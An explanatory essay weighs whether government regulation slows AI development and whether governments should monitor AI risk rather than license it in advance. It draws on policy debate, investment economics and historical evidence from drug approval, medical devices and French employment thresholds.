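# Does government regulation slow AI development, and should governments monitor risk instead of controlling it in advance?

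## What exactly is in dispute?

Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation consists of the laws, standards and official procedures that governments use to try to shape how companies build, release and use AI systems. The European Union has a general AI law, the AI Act. The United States has no federal equivalent and relies on state laws, older federal laws and voluntary agreements with developers.

Arguments about how much further governments should go often merge two claims. The first is an empirical claim that rules and procedures slow AI down. The second is a recommendation that governments watch for danger and restrict developers only once they find it. Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, made both in the Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026). Londoño warned against "rigid rules that could smother a fast-moving technology"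 and recommended an "early alert system" instead of licensing: the tests that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, runs on new models by agreement with their developers.

Even if regulation slows AI development, it does not follow that governments should monitor risk instead of controlling it in advance. One still has to weigh the drawbacks of delay against the harm it prevents. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, have much sympathy for the complaint that regulators stifled nuclear power, but they point out that hardly anyone would leave the private ownership of nuclear weapons to the market. The case for monitoring first also requires that a government can see danger coming and can act while the damage is still small or reparable.

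The empirical claim does not follow from the recommendation either. Winter and Bullock want governments to hold off on restrictive rules partly because officials are bad at predicting technology. They cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a US law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it. A rule that becomes obsolete so quickly is a poor idea even if it does not slow development.

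Some people hold other combinations of these views. In 2023 Thierry Breton, then the EU's industry commissioner, defended the planned AI Act and rejected the charge that Europe was holding up generative AI. People who favour a halt to frontier development agree that rules can slow AI, and want them to. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, took two positions within nine days. Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* (2023) recounts that he asked the US Senate for an agency to license powerful AI and then warned that OpenAI would leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act. His explanation, "The details really matter," is a fair objection to treating all regulation as if it had the same effect.

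### Four meanings of "slow"

The "AI" in "regulation slows AI" can stand for at least four things.

- Progress at the frontier, meaning growth in what frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) can do. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed a licensing rule for advanced chips on data centre operators in five countries, in order to restrict China's access to computing power, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026).
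- The release of finished models. In 2023 Google offered its chatbot Bard in 180 countries but withheld it from the EU and Canada, reportedly because of privacy rules, as Brookings noted. The extra time before a finished product reaches users is a release delay.
- Adoption by businesses and the public. Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, told the New York City Council on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that a package of ten bills could discourage local firms from using AI.
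- The entry of new firms. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the American Enterprise Institute, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic can absorb the cost of government approval much more easily than a start-up can.

A study of one of these does not settle questions about another. Launch dates reflect Bard's absence from Europe, but a measure of frontier progress does not, since Google had already built the system and was running it elsewhere. The number of new AI companies measures entry, but it could fall while a handful of very large developers advanced the frontier. Adoption depends on thousands of ordinary firms, most of which will never train a model.

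The four can also move in opposite directions. A licence that keeps small firms out may strengthen the large ones, and Brookings compared such a licence to a moat around a castle. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of what AI researchers across the world agree on, cites business polling in which safety and risk have become a leading obstacle to adoption. If so, a safety check that delays a release by some weeks might speed up adoption afterwards. A strict law can also drive investment from one country to another and leave the world total unchanged.

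It therefore matters whether an argument is about slower development of frontier models or slower adoption of AI. Fears of catastrophe mostly concern frontier models, while much of the economic benefit comes from adoption. Evidence that a privacy law held back a chatbot is thus only weak evidence about whether the benefits of licensing frontier models would outweigh the drawbacks.

### From existing law to a ban

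Governments have a range of measures open to them, which run roughly as follows from the lightest to the heaviest.

1. Enforcing existing law after harm. Under President Biden four US agencies announced that they would apply the statutes they already had to scams, discrimination and other old abuses that AI makes easier.
2. Disclosure and incident reporting. California and New York require frontier developers to publish their policies for catastrophic risk, as Winter and Bullock note.
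3. Voluntary testing. CAISI's agreements are of this kind. So is the framework for sharing frontier models with federal evaluators under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which, as Koonin observes in a paper on AI regulation, expressly rules out any reading of it as authority for mandatory licensing.
4. Mandatory testing. New York City obliges employers who screen job applicants with AI to submit the software to an outside audit.
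5. Licensing. The agency that Altman proposed in 2023 would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away again, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors.
6. A ban, such as a treaty that prohibits frontier AI development.

The order reflects how far the state intrudes on a developer's decisions, but it is a poor guide to expense, since a badly drafted reporting law could cost more than a simple licence. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* finds that licensing may be infeasible without a dedicated agency and agreed standards, and that it may burden firms with few resources the most. It adds that many of these concerns also apply to disclosure, registration and auditing.

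A monitor-first approach is a policy in which government gathers information on AI risk and restricts developers only when it detects danger. Pre-emptive control means rules that bind developers before anyone has found harm or a specific danger, such as licences, mandatory approval or bans. Mandatory testing can be either. It is a form of monitoring if developers must hand over the results but may release the model whatever they show. If they can't release the model until it passes, the test is in effect a licence. Enforcement after harm is a lighter approach that hardly counts as monitoring, since officials need not look at anything until somebody complains.

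Monitoring can itself be regulation. A law that makes companies report incidents binds them before any particular danger has come to light, and it may penalize those that fail to report. Unlike pre-emptive control, it leaves them free to build and release what they like. The slogan "monitoring, not regulation" obscures this overlap. It comes from *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on how to detect a loss of control over AI from public sources. The paper acknowledges that the most informative signals are accessible only through regulatory powers or structured data-sharing arrangements, so a government that compelled nothing would depend on what companies chose to show it.

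Governments that act only on detected danger can still decide in advance how they will respond. Legislators can specify a test result, incident or threshold that triggers a stated response. Frontier developers have already voluntarily adopted "if-then commitments" of this type. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) describes the tests behind them as tripwires and argues that states should have the power to verify and enforce the commitments. A law giving states that power would be passed before danger was detected but would restrict a developer only afterwards, so it belongs with the monitor-first approach.

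### The Collingridge dilemma

Much of the disagreement goes back to a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's bad effects, a society has to know what they are and be able to change the technology, but it is seldom able to do both at once. In the early years designers can still change the technology easily, but its effects appear only when people use it on a large scale. By then firms and customers depend on it and resist interference. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes Collingridge as writing that once people can see that a technology needs altering, change "has become expensive, difficult and time-consuming".

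Regulators can focus on the wrong danger or act too late, as the histories of trains and cars show. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser recall that authorities in the early steam age worried that passengers would suffocate at more than 20 miles an hour, but neglected the pressure vessels, whose explosions were a real danger. Countries began to clean up cars only after putting millions of dirty ones on the road, according to the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks*.

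The dilemma favours neither side. Advocates of monitoring stress the risk of acting too early, when rules made in ignorance may hit the wrong target, while advocates of pre-emptive control stress the risk of acting too late. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma" for general-purpose AI: acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. The report makes no policy recommendation.

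The dilemma is distinct from the pacing problem, the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it. A parliament that could legislate overnight would have no pacing problem, but it would still not know what to enact while a technology was new. Technology Liberation Front, a policy blog, nonetheless treats the dilemma as little more than a restatement of the pacing problem.

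Collingridge proposed ways to cope with the dilemma. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that scholars cite it far more often than they engage with the rest of his work, which recommends keeping several technical options open, preferring technologies whose errors people can correct, and managing how deeply any one technology becomes entrenched. Later experience partly supports him. Nuclear power was his leading example of an uncontrollable technology, yet *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts it, along with civil aviation, among the successes of risk management. Engineers could build in layers of redundancy, and a small number of competent organisations ran the plants. The article finds control harder when a technology consists of diffuse and weakly defined capabilities. General-purpose AI looks like a mixture of the two cases, because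 its capabilities are very diffuse but only a few companies are at the frontier.

Much also depends on whether legislators can correct their mistakes. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser, in The Regulatory Review, call the choice between misguided rules and dangerous inaction a fallacy, because a legislature can change a rule it got wrong, though they admit that institutions tend to prefer stability. Adam Thierer, a long-standing advocate of "permissionless innovation", is less hopeful. In Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), he cites a 2017 Deloitte survey in which 68 per cent of US federal regulations had never been updated and another 17 per cent had been updated only once. Some of those rules may not need changing, but the figures are still discouraging for anyone who plans to legislate now and fix mistakes later.

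### Who makes which claim

Governments make both claims and do not always act on them. Business Standard reported that President Donald Trump told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit on 19 November 2026 that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation" that would stifle AI. His administration had issued the chip-licensing rule days earlier. In the spring, according to the Washington Examiner, some of his officials had wanted the White House to regulate AI "like an FDA drug", which would mean requiring approval before sale. The European Commission, which had championed the AI Act, announced in the autumn of 2025 that it planned to revise the law before all of it had come into force.

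Industry is divided over regulation. Tomkowitz objected that several of the New York bills would hold firms to standards that regulators had not yet written. This is an example of regulatory uncertainty, in which firms do not know what the rules are or will be, or how officials will enforce them. Yet ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported in September that technology companies were urgently warning of AI's dangers while Washington did little. AEI does not doubt that Altman's worries are sincere, but is not surprised that an established company would ask for licences that its challengers would struggle to afford.

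Libertarian scholars most firmly link the claim that regulation slows AI development to the claim that governments should not control risk in advance. Thierer, in testimony to the House Judiciary Committee in 2025, called European technology rules "both preemptive and precautionary in character" and urged Congress to keep them out of America. The proposed alternative is to rely on existing law, with lawsuits and product recalls after harm occurs. The Technology Liberation Front essay still accepts strict precaution where harm is highly probable, irreversible or catastrophic, and gives autonomous weapons as an example. Londoño (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, favours new legislation if it is light.

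*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) starts from the opposite position but makes a similar exception. It sorts risks by urgency and consequence, calls for assessment before deployment when a risk is urgent and its effects would be widespread and hard to reverse, and assigns other risks to long-term monitoring or routine management. Both sides would therefore control some AI in advance, but they disagree about whether that should include frontier models.

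Winter and Bullock take a middle position. They want governments to collect information and spend almost without limit on the capacity to regulate, but to hold off on restrictive rules until the need is clear. Bullock (2026) concedes that a libertarian may expect a government with that capacity to regulate even when there is no need.

Many safety researchers also want monitoring, as preparation for restraint. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls for mandatory reporting of AI capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, with protection for whistleblowers, so that governments know when to step in. It argues that they must do so before anyone builds a system directly capable of causing catastrophe, and before AI can automate AI research.

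## How could regulation slow AI, and how could it speed it up?

Most claims that regulation slows AI rest on five mechanisms. Compliance takes money and staff, approval takes time, fixed costs burden small firms most, uncertainty about future rules makes firms postpone investment, and strict rules in one country may lead developers to move to another. Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in the London School of Economics discussion paper *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, find all five in the European policy debate. Other mechanisms can speed AI up, and a single law can trigger several of both kinds.

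### Money, staff and small firms

Developers have less to spend on research if they must document their data, test for listed risks and pay lawyers to check the results. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026), which argues for automating this work, cites one estimate that complying with the EU's AI Act could account for up to 17 per cent of an AI system's total cost, and another that it could cost up to €400,000 for some types of system. The first estimate dates from 2021, three years before the EU adopted the Act. Such forecasts tend to be too high. Porter and van der Linde (1995) explain in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* that the companies that supply the figures often oppose the rule, and that the forecasts assume nobody will find a cheaper way to comply.

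Fixed paperwork costs of €400,000 would consume a fifth of a start-up's €2 million budget, but they would not noticeably slow a frontier developer. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, projects that a single training run for a large frontier model will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, and €400,000 is less than 0.1% of that. A cost that grew with the size of the model could slow frontier developers. So could a shortage of staff, if a law required tests that only a few specialists in each company knew how to run.

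Harm to small firms may still affect the frontier later. In *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation*, a paper for a Brussels think tank whose members include Amazon and Microsoft, Meyers and de Streel (2026) point out that digital innovation often comes from unexpected places. ChatGPT came from OpenAI, which few people had considered a global technology leader. A rule that shut out the next such firm would slow nobody today but might remove a future challenger. The size of that loss is hard to judge. Meyers and de Streel note that many economists think innovation is highest at a moderate level of competition, because a secure monopolist has little reason to innovate and a very small firm cannot afford large bets. The second problem is serious when one training run costs a billion dollars.

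### Waiting for approval

Requiring approval before release interrupts the trial and error companies use to improve their products. China has required security assessments of public chatbots since 2023, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that Baidu had to hold back its ERNIE Bot for about six months while regulators finished their assessment. Most of the leading Chinese models then passed within weeks, once the paperwork had become standard. The delay therefore depends partly on the regulator's experience, and the first applicants may wait much longer than later ones.

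Delay also depends on what counts as a new product. Porter and van der Linde complained that US clean-air law required firms to revise their permits extensively for any change in production that might affect air quality, however small the likely effect. AI developers update their models often, so a law that required new approval for every update could cause more delay than the review of the original model.

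Delaying a model's release does not always slow development. Suppose a developer finishes a model every 90 days, and a new law requires a 30-day review before release. If engineers work on the next model during the review, each model comes out 30 days later, but the developer still releases about four a year. If they cannot start the next model until reviewers approve the last one, the cycle lengthens to 120 days and the developer releases about three a year.

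| | No review | Work continues during review | Work waits for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model released | day 90 | day 120 | day 120 |
| Fourth model released | day 360 | day 390 | day 480 |
| Eighth model released | day 720 | day 750 | day 960 |
| Models per year | 4.1 | 4.1 | 3.0 |

If work on the next model continues during the 30-day wait, the public gets each model 30 days late. If work stops, the delay grows by 30 days with each model, and the eighth arrives eight months late. The first launch after the law comes on day 120 in both cases, so only the intervals between launches can show whether the law has slowed development.

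Many real cases would fall in between. If each review stops work on the next model for *w* days, the cycle lasts 90 + *w* days, so a ten-day pause would mean about 3.7 models a year. *w* depends on several facts about the developer.

- Revenue. A company that pays for each training run out of sales of its last model may have to wait for the money. A company with plenty of investors' cash can start at once, although it will be selling an older model for a month.
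- User feedback. If engineers have to see how the public uses a model before they can decide what to train next, a review postpones that decision. If they learn mostly from their own tests, it postpones very little.
- Internal use. Engineers who use a finished model to write code and run experiments benefit from it before the public does, provided that the law restricts only release. A law that also prohibited internal use before approval would take that benefit away for 30 days in every cycle.
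- Idle hardware. Chips account for roughly half to two-thirds of the cost of developing a frontier model, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*, so a developer has a strong reason to keep them busy during a review.

A review also slows development if reviewers demand changes, because engineers have to leave the next model to repair the last one. The agency's capacity can also limit the pace of releases. If a review took 120 days and officials could examine two models at once, the developer could still release four models a year. If they could examine only one at a time, the developer could release no more than three a year, however fast it built them.

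These facts mostly give a well-funded frontier developer reason to keep working, at least under a law that covers only release. A short review under such a law would delay release but do little to slow progress at the frontier. Requiring a licence before training begins would delay the development work itself.

### Moving to another country

Industry groups often warn that strict rules will drive developers abroad. Abiri cites a survey by Tech Nation, a British network for start-ups, in which 43 per cent of UK founders said they were actively considering moving their headquarters out of the country. Founders who consider moving may not do so, however, and Tech Nation's evidence also pointed to shortages of skilled staff and of capital for growing firms, which deregulation would not fix.

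Moving abroad frees a developer from only some rules. A laboratory that leaves a country must still follow that country's laws on what companies may sell there if it wants to keep its customers. Laws on how companies train models usually apply only to training done within the country. The risk of relocation is therefore a stronger objection to national limits on training than to national tests before sale. *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2013) concludes that strict environmental rules push some industry abroad but are not the main influence on trade or investment, which suggests that the effect is modest.

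### Why firms wait for an unknown rule

A firm may postpone a project because of a possible future rule, even one that will probably never be adopted. The theory comes from the economics of investment. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, imagines a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year for ever. A widget sells for $100 today, but next year the price will change permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal chances. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, the factory is worth $300 more than it costs if the firm builds it now. If the firm instead waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, the opportunity is worth $386 in today's money. The firm gains $86 by waiting, even though it gives up a year's sales and may never build. This gain is an option value, which comes from keeping a choice open until more is known.

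The same reasoning applies to laws. Suppose an AI product costs $80 million to build and will be worth $100 million, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the legislature will pass a law next year making it worthless. The expected loss from the law is only $10 million, so the project still looks profitable.

- If the firm builds now, it gains on average 0.9 × $100 million − $80 million = $10 million.
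- If it waits a year, at a cost of $4 million to keep the team together, and builds only if the bill fails, it gains on average 0.9 × $20 million − $4 million = $14 million.

The firm should wait. Now suppose the legislature has already passed a milder law that costs the firm exactly $10 million. The expected cost is the same as before, but the firm has nothing to learn by waiting. It gains $10 million by building now and $6 million by building a year later, so it builds now.

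Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the general rule. A firm should invest now only if the cost of delay is greater than the chance that the investment proves a mistake, multiplied by the loss if it does. In the example, delay costs $4 million and the expected loss is 0.1 × $80 million = $8 million, so the firm should wait. Only possible bad news affects this calculation. The chance that the legislature will pass a generous subsidy does not make the firm build sooner, because it could wait and still receive the subsidy.

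The effect depends on three conditions, some of which fit frontier AI badly. First, the investment must be hard to reverse. A developer can sell its chips or use them for a different model, although Pindyck counts even computers as partly irreversible because they resell for far less than their original price. Second, waiting must not cost the firm more than it gains. If a rival would take $10 million of business during the delay, the cost of waiting in the example exceeds $8 million and the firm should build now. Frontier developers race one another, so they are probably less willing to wait than a firm with no close rival. Third, the firm must expect the uncertainty to be resolved soon, because otherwise, as Bernanke points out, it has no reason to wait. A bill with a vote next spring should therefore delay more investment than a vague worry that the government will act on AI one day.

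Businesses that use AI but don't develop it can also run small trials. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, adds this option to the usual two of investing or waiting. A company that waits can still invest later but learns nothing about how the technology would work in its own offices, while a trial lets it learn at limited cost. If companies can run trials, uncertainty might reduce the scale of adoption without stopping it.

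Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, go further and argue that uncertainty does more damage than regulation, especially to small firms. Much of their evidence comes from outside AI, such as the finding that the first makers of a new type of medical device spend about a third longer in US approval than those who follow them. They are right that deregulation can also create uncertainty. They think President Trump's executive order against "burdensome" state AI laws may do this, because it threatens litigation against those laws and companies must guess which will survive. A government with no rules that might impose some at short notice would create the same problem.

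### Clear rules, trust and common standards

If uncertainty makes firms wait, a law that ends the uncertainty should lead them to make the investments they postponed. Bernanke associates the end of uncertainty with an investment boom. Part of the gain only makes up for a delay that the debate over the law caused, and a law can be clear and still ruin firms. Firms must also believe that the law will last. Porter and van der Linde wanted regulators to promise that a standard would stay in place for, say, five years. The EU has delayed parts of the AI Act because technical standards were not ready. Meyers and de Streel worry that companies will now drag out the writing of standards in the hope of further delays.

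Rules may also increase adoption by giving customers reason to trust a product. Most buyers cannot inspect an AI system. If they cannot tell a careful developer's product from a careless one's, they will not pay extra for the care, and the careful developer loses money on it. Ambec and colleagues describe the same problem with environmentally clean products, which can vanish from a competitive market unless something like an official label identifies them. A safety certificate could help AI products if buyers believed it. The gain may be small, since Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen report that some privacy laws improved consumer trust only slightly.

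Common standards help when each company's investment is worthwhile only if others make matching ones. In the early 1990s, European regulators required mobile networks to use a single standard, GSM, while several standards competed in the United States. Meyers and de Streel credit the requirement with helping Nokia and Ericsson become world leaders. They also warn that choosing a standard too early can commit an industry to an inferior technology. That risk is serious with AI because the methods for testing models are changing. A shared format for safety documents would be safer than a fixed list of tests. It would save developers from preparing the same evidence several times without requiring them to use tests that may soon be out of date.

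### The Porter hypothesis

The boldest claim for regulation is that it makes firms more inventive. Michael Porter of Harvard Business School put it forward in 1991 and developed it with Claas van der Linde in 1995. They argued that well-designed environmental standards can lead to "innovation offsets", innovations that recover some or more than all of the cost of compliance. One of their examples is the Robbins Company, a jewellery maker that faced closure for breaking its pollution permits. It installed a system that recycled all its plating water. The system cost $220,000, while a conventional treatment plant would have cost about $500,000. It also saved more than $115,000 a year and improved the quality of the plating.

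Porter and van der Linde argue that a firm may need a law to make it do something profitable because managers have limited attention and poor information, and organisations resist change. Other researchers have since offered more exact explanations. In one model that Ambec and colleagues describe, a manager keeps putting off a profitable improvement because the cost comes now and the benefit later, until a rule forces the decision.

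Porter and van der Linde's argument depends heavily on how rules are designed. They want regulators to set a goal and let firms choose how to meet it, because a rule that names the "best available technology" gives nobody a reason to look for a better one. They also prefer strict rules to lax ones, because a firm can satisfy a lax rule by adding a filter at the end of the pipe but has to redesign the process to satisfy a strict one. Later studies suggest strictness helps only up to a point. Meyers and de Streel report that innovation often rises with strictness at first and then falls, as costs exceed the benefits or firms give up and leave the market.

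Economists distinguish a weak and a strong form of the Porter hypothesis. The weak form is that well-designed rules spur innovation, whether or not the innovation benefits the firm. The strong form is that in many cases the innovation more than pays for the cost of compliance, making the firm more competitive. Ambec and colleagues reviewed twenty years of research on environmental rules and found that the evidence mostly supports the weak form and mostly contradicts the strong one. Critics had expected this result. The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?* summarises a reply by Karen Palmer and two other economists, who put American spending on pollution control in 1992 at $102 billion and the gains that offset it at less than $2 billion.

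According to Meyers and de Streel, there is little research on whether the hypothesis holds for digital rules. One reason to doubt it is that pollution is often wasted material, so a factory that emits less may also buy less, and digital rules may not bring similar savings. Some AI safety work could still pay for itself. A developer that has to find out why its model gives false answers may end up with a model that customers prefer. But testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon does nothing for ordinary customers. The strong form is therefore more plausible for rules about reliability than for rules about catastrophic misuse.

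Meyers and de Streel add that a rule can induce innovation only if firms have a realistic way to comply. Carbon prices worked partly because wind and solar power were already improving. A law requiring proof that a frontier model could never cause serious harm would amount to a ban if nobody knew how to produce that proof.

### The same amount of innovation, in a different direction

Others argue that rules change what firms invent without much changing how much they invent. Tomić and Dragičević give the example of carbon pricing, which shifted patents from combustion engines to clean technology. Something similar may be happening inside AI companies. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on how companies handle the ethics and safety of AI, finds that staff often win funding for this work by pointing to laws, including some that have not yet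 taken effect.

Requiring approval can also make firms more cautious in their research. Firms that have to prove a product safe will favour projects likely to pass, and a small improvement is usually easier to prove safe than something wholly new.

Whether redirecting research counts as slowing AI depends on what one measures. Suppose a developer has 100 researchers, and a new law leads it to move ten of them from making models more capable to making them safer. The company does as much research as before, and its patent count and research budget might not change. But its models will gain new capabilities more slowly, unless the safety work also makes them more capable.

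## What happened to innovation in other regulated industries?

Governments have regulated other industries for decades, and economists have measured what companies invented before and after the rules changed. It is hard to know what would have happened without the rules, so good studies use a comparison, such as the same industry in another country, firms just too small for a rule to apply, or products that officials exempted. Medicines have the longest record and are the usual model for proposals to require AI developers to get approval before release.

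### New medicines after 1962

A 1938 US law required companies to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe. They could sell the drug if the agency did not object within 60 days. In 1962 Congress added a requirement to prove that the drug worked, made the FDA's explicit approval necessary, and gave the agency control over tests on patients. The new law was mainly about whether drugs worked, but it was prompted by a safety scare over thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies around the world. According to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the agency, had already refused to approve thalidomide under the 1938 law.

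Companies introduced an average of 41.5 "new chemical entities" a year in the United States between 1951 and 1962, but only 16.1 a year between 1963 and 1970. The term means drugs with a single active ingredient that nobody had sold before. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) estimated how much of this fall the 1962 drug law had caused. He used data from the 15 years up to 1962 to build a model that predicted the number of new drugs from recent prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already invented. The model fits the rises and falls of those years well. For the years after 1962 it predicts 41 new drugs a year, about 25 more than companies actually introduced, and Peltzman attributed the whole gap to the law.

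That attribution is the main weakness of the study. The model has no measure of how hard it was to discover a drug, so it counts the effects of anything else that changed in the early 1960s as effects of the law. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas list several other possible causes in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*. Chemists may have made the easy discoveries in the 1950s. Advances in toxicology may have led careful companies to run more tests anyway. Thalidomide itself frightened doctors and manufacturers, and one witness told a Senate hearing that companies would have tried fewer adventurous drugs even if the FDA had done nothing.

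Grabowski and his co-authors used Britain as a comparison because its drug companies were similar but worked under very different rules, which the government did not tighten substantially until 1971. They measured how many new drugs each country's industry discovered and introduced at home for a given amount of research spending.

| New drugs per $10 million of research (1963 dollars) | United States | Britain |
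|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| 1962–66 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| 1966–70 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 1970–74 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

By the late 1960s this measure had fallen about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If American companies would have had the same threefold fall without the 1962 law, the law caused a further twofold fall. A regression on the same data gives a similar estimate, that the law multiplied the average cost of a new drug by 2.3. When Grabowski and colleagues instead measured the strictness of regulation by the time the FDA took to approve a drug, which rose from seven months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967, the estimated multiple was 1.86.

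The British comparison has only two years of data from before 1962, which is very little to base a trend on. But it probably understates the effect. British companies wanted to sell in America, so the US law raised their costs too, and the comparison counts the resulting decline as one that would have happened without the law.

### Were the lost drugs useful?

The fall in the number of new drugs would have been a success if the law had kept out only drugs that did not work. Peltzman looked for signs that buyers before 1962 had wasted their money. If salesmen had fooled them, they should have given up on the new drugs with experience. But drugs introduced in 1960–62 averaged 8.3 per cent of the prescriptions in their category both after one year and after four.

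He then turned to people who should have known better than ordinary buyers.

- Hospitals were slow to buy the drugs of 1960–62, which took 5.6 per cent of hospital sales in their categories after a year, against 14 per cent elsewhere. After four years the hospital share had doubled and was close to the share outside.
- Illinois and California kept lists of drugs for which they would reimburse pharmacies that supplied poor patients. If the law had screened out bad drugs, the later ones should have appeared on these lists more often. In Illinois 31 per cent of the older drugs and 27 per cent of the newer ones appeared, and in California 43 and 29 per cent.
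- The American Medical Association's guide to drugs gave the law some support. By Peltzman's deliberately harsh reading, the guide cast doubt on the effectiveness or value for money of 20 per cent of the drugs from 1960–62 and just under 10 per cent of those from 1964–70.

Peltzman concluded that buyers were already turning away from bad drugs before the law. Drugs described as doubtful in the medical guide lost about 13 per cent of their market share each year. Leaving out any effect on safety, he put the law's net cost to patients at the equivalent of a 5 to 10 per cent tax on prescriptions. He thought an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have had much the same results.

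The FDA's own evidence supports the opposite conclusion. The 1962 law also required a review of drugs the agency had allowed onto the market since 1938 on proof of safety alone. Thirty panels of outside experts examined about 3,400 products and found only 12 per cent effective for every use their makers claimed. After further trials and court cases, the FDA judged about a third of the drugs ineffective.

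The panels and Peltzman disagree partly because they looked at different products. The panels reviewed drugs of every kind, while Peltzman concentrated on new chemical entities and largely left out combinations of existing drugs, which he admitted the medical guide criticised extensively. The more serious problem is that he relied on buyers to judge whether drugs worked. Many illnesses get better by themselves, so a doctor who sees patients recover cannot easily tell whether the drug helped. Steady sales for four years are therefore weak evidence that a drug works. The FDA was defending a law it administers, but it had the results of controlled trials.

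Even by the FDA's figures, most of the missing drugs would probably have been useful. If the law kept 25 new drugs a year off the market, as Peltzman estimated, and a third of them would have been worthless, patients still lost about 17 useful drugs a year. The British comparison implies a smaller loss. If the law multiplied the cost of a drug by 1.86 to 2.3, and companies would have spent the same on research without it, patients lost roughly 9 to 14 useful drugs a year. These rough estimates assume that the lost drugs resembled the earlier ones.

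Higher quality did not make up for the smaller number of new drugs. Grabowski and his co-authors found that average sales per new drug nearly doubled between the late 1950s and the late 1960s, but the share of the market held by drugs introduced in the previous five years fell from 20 per cent to 5.5 per cent.

The cost of a delay also depends heavily on the product being delayed. According to a summary from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, the economist Casey Mulligan revisited Peltzman's question and estimated that each half-year of delay in approving the COVID-19 vaccines cost the United States about a trillion dollars, although regulators had moved unusually fast. An average over many ordinary drugs would miss most of the damage from holding back one very valuable product.

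Some of the delay may have come from a shortage of reviewers. According to the FDA, the long argument about slow access to medicines died down after 1992, when Congress let the agency charge companies fees to pay for reviews and the agency committed to performance goals.

### Removing approval for medical devices

Unlike the drug studies, which examine added requirements, *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) examines loosened ones. The FDA has moved some established types of medical device into classes with lighter approval, and the paper compares these with types that were not moved. The deregulated types attracted more new technologies, of higher quality, especially from small and inexperienced firms. Severe injuries and malfunctions did not increase, and they declined for mature technologies and where makers faced a high risk of lawsuits. This fits the idea that technical standards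 and liability can partly replace approval.

Fiedler's *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"* summarises an earlier version of the study, which found large effects. When a type of device left the strictest class, patents rose by 15 a year from a base of 8, and new products by 2.3 a year from a base of 0.5. Fiedler described that version's safety results as mixed and somewhat noisy. The FDA also had years of experience with these devices before it relaxed the rules, and presumably chose those it considered safe. So the results support lighter rules for products that regulators understand well, but are much weaker evidence about unfamiliar ones.

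### French firms with 49 employees

A French company that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with its own budget, form a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative, among other duties. Many firms stay just below 50 employees. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) examined whether these firms also invent less.

The researchers first compared firms of different sizes and found that the share that innovated dropped sharply just below the threshold of 50 employees. Firms of that size might differ in other ways, so the researchers then looked at how each firm responded when foreign demand for its exports rose. Firms usually innovate more when this happens, because they can sell the result to more customers. Firms just below the threshold responded much less, apparently to avoid growing past it.

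This is stronger evidence of cause than Peltzman's forecast, since changes in export markets have nothing to do with French labour law. The size of the effect is less certain. Aghion and colleagues estimate that the rules lower innovation across the French economy by 5.7 per cent, which would cut annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 per cent. They did not observe France without the rules, so the estimate depends on a theoretical model of how firms compete and grow. It also leaves out any benefits of the rules, and Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that society might value job security enough to justify them.

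Only minor inventions declined. There was no drop in patents that later inventors cited often or whose text was unusually novel. A firm with 49 employees has little reason to pursue a small improvement that would add three workers and bring new duties, but a breakthrough that would double its size is still worth pursuing.

Other kinds of rule may have the opposite effect. Aghion and his co-authors cite an earlier study of multinational companies, which found that strict laws against dismissal reduced radical inventions but not minor ones. That is plausible, because a company that cannot easily dismiss staff takes a greater risk when it hires them for an ambitious project. Unlike a rule that applies at a threshold, which discourages growth, a rule that makes failure expensive discourages risky projects.

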